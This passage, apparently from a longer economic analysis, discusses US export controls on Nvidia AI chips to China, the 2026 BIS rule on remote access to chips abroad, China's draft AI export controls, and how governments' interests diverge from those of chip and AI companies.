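The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has since repeatedly changed the terms for Nvidia's sales there. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describe most of the recent changes.

| Date | American terms | What happened in China |
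|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China | Sales stopped |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government | Beijing objected on security grounds, and large orders never came |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the much more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff | Beijing let in limited numbers |
| November 2026 | Licences still available | Nvidia stopped shipping |

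Under the January terms, Nvidia can send China no more than half as many chips as it ships to American customers. It must also show that the exports won't reduce American supply, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

The US and Chinese governments could each block Nvidia's chip sales to China, Washington by refusing exports and Beijing by refusing imports. In August 2025, Nvidia expected to sell $2–5 billion worth of H20 chips in a single quarter if the restrictions eased, and the US government would have received $300–750 million of that. Instead, Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China that quarter were "essentially nil", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

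The H200 did only slightly better. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 per cent of its revenue. If the 25 per cent tariff applied to all of these sales, it brought the US government about $600 million, though Chinese customers may have borne part of the cost. In November the company said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before.

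About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* puts the price at around $27,000 each, which would make them worth about $16 billion. It isn't clear how many Nvidia had been paid for.

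Chinese technology companies wanted more chips than Beijing would let them have. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each. Others bought through intermediaries, who were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight. Most of the price increase therefore went to resellers, as with smuggled chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price.

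Nvidia's loss is harder to estimate. In 2025 Huang estimated that China could be a $50 billion market for the company, growing by 50 per cent a year, but he was campaigning for permission to sell there. Nvidia's total revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If it could sell every chip it made to customers elsewhere, losing the Chinese market cost it little that quarter. The loss will grow if supply catches up with demand, or if Chinese customers get used to Chinese chips.

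### Rented chips in other countries

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could rent them in data centres abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rules forbade exports to third countries "for" a Chinese company but didn't clearly cover selling computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

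On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or with a parent company there. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

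The rule applies to chips that customers have already bought. The owner of a foreign data centre needs American permission to start renting installed chips to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. This threat gives Washington leverage over the owners, even though it still can't switch off chips installed abroad.

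According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not an export. Foreign companies that built data centres on that advice now face a rule they couldn't have planned for. In terms of the example, they have reason to raise their estimate of *w* for all American chips, including those they never meant to rent to anyone in China.

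The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year. That is 10–14 per cent of Nvidia's current annual rate of data-centre sales. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports both views.

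Lost orders reduce a chip supplier's sales only when it can make more chips than its remaining customers want. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and has orders for 130. If it loses orders for 20, it still sells 100. If it can make 150 the next year and would have had orders for 150, the same loss leaves it with 20 unsold chips. Data-centre operators are more exposed, because they have already paid for buildings and equipment and may not replace a lost tenant as quickly as Nvidia can replace a buyer.

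### China's draft controls on AI

In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A Chinese developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on any of several measures. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the calculation limit, but four had passed the parameter limit. The draft would completely ban exports of AI agents for uses such as national defence, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

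China has long used this list of controlled technologies for goods that other countries can hardly get elsewhere, such as rare-earth processing. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), sees the draft as a way for Beijing to control how much it exports and to whom. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Exporters had to start registering at once, so Beijing gained information about their business before it restricted any sales.

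Open-weight models limit what Beijing can withhold, because the draft rules don't cover technology that developers have already made public. ChinaTalk notes that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules take effect, so the threat of controls could briefly increase the supply of open-weight models.

China's planned export curbs would mainly hurt Chinese developers. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a developer could get automatic approval to run a covered model in its own foreign data centre. But American rules make it hard for a Chinese company to fill such a data centre with the best chips. Together, the two governments' rules could leave Chinese developers with few ways to earn money abroad from their largest models.

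### Preserving a lead or building up a competitor

Supporters of American chip controls can point to China's shortage of computing power. Nvidia's H200 is two generations behind the company's latest chips, yet Chinese chips can't match it, according to CNA. The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of the 10²⁶ calculations in Beijing's draft. The rising price of unofficial H200s also suggests that Chinese companies aren't satisfied with the chips they can buy at home.

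Nvidia argues that blocking all exports only helped its foreign competitors. Chinese companies stepped up work on their own chips after 2022, and customers increasingly regard Huawei's Ascend design as good enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In November 2025, when the H20 was legal to sell, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that geopolitics and an "increasingly competitive market" had prevented large Chinese orders (Climateer Investing, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) describes how the chip shortage has also pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient research. Nvidia has a large financial interest in its argument, but Chinese competition has grown.

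The effect of withholding chips on the supplier's gain depends heavily on whether China would have built its own chip industry anyway. China set up a national fund for this in 2014, eight years before the main American controls. American officials hoped that selling the H200 would slow China's push for independence. But Beijing held back chips that its own companies wanted, and considered making buyers take a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Supporters of controls can say this proves that Beijing would have favoured its own manufacturers whatever Washington did, though opponents can answer that Beijing became so wary only because Washington had already cut it off once.

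The evidence suggests that the controls have so far kept China short of good chips, but have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Even if this trade-off benefits Washington, it may hurt Nvidia, which loses sales now and could face a stronger competitor later. American model developers benefit because their Chinese competitors have less compute.

The fear of dependence that Chatham House describes has also led governments outside the rivalry, including the European Union, Japan, India and several Gulf states, to invest in AI of their own. According to Al Majalla, most accept that they will depend on American or Chinese technology for some time. Partial independence should still improve the terms they can get.

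### When a company and its government want different things

Even a company that can promise its foreign customers a reliable service can't promise that its government will never interfere. Suppose it has ten customers like A, each of which puts the chance that the government will order a cut-off at 0.25. Each will pay 0.075 less, so the company loses 0.75 in all. The government may use its power against only one of the ten, and any concession the government wins won't appear in the company's accounts.

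In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for national security reasons. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models on 12 June and that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The interruption raised concerns that delays would help Chinese developers, according to *Anthropic Brings Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (dpa-AFX, 2026). Anthropic lost sales for less than three weeks, but foreign customers may remember the interruption for longer.

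Chinese companies face the same problem. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent developer that had moved to Singapore. Beijing wanted China to keep the technology, and its security review led the companies to undo the deal, so Manus's owners lost their buyer. Under the October draft, such a sale would need an export licence.

A government can bring its interests closer to the company's by taking part of the revenue, as Washington did with Nvidia. This gives it a financial reason to approve more of the sales that it restricts as dangerous. It can also trade access for other benefits. In July 2026 the United States allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips there without a licence. The Emirates had supported an American military operation and reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure,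 according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). In this case the power to withhold benefited both Washington, which gained an investor, and chip companies, which gained easier access to a rich market.

More often the government has to punish companies to keep them from selling. In February 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment worth $126 million through South Korea to a blacklisted buyer in China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. Suppose such a sale earns $40 million in profit. A company that cared only about money would still sell if it thought the chance of paying the penalty was below about 16 per cent.
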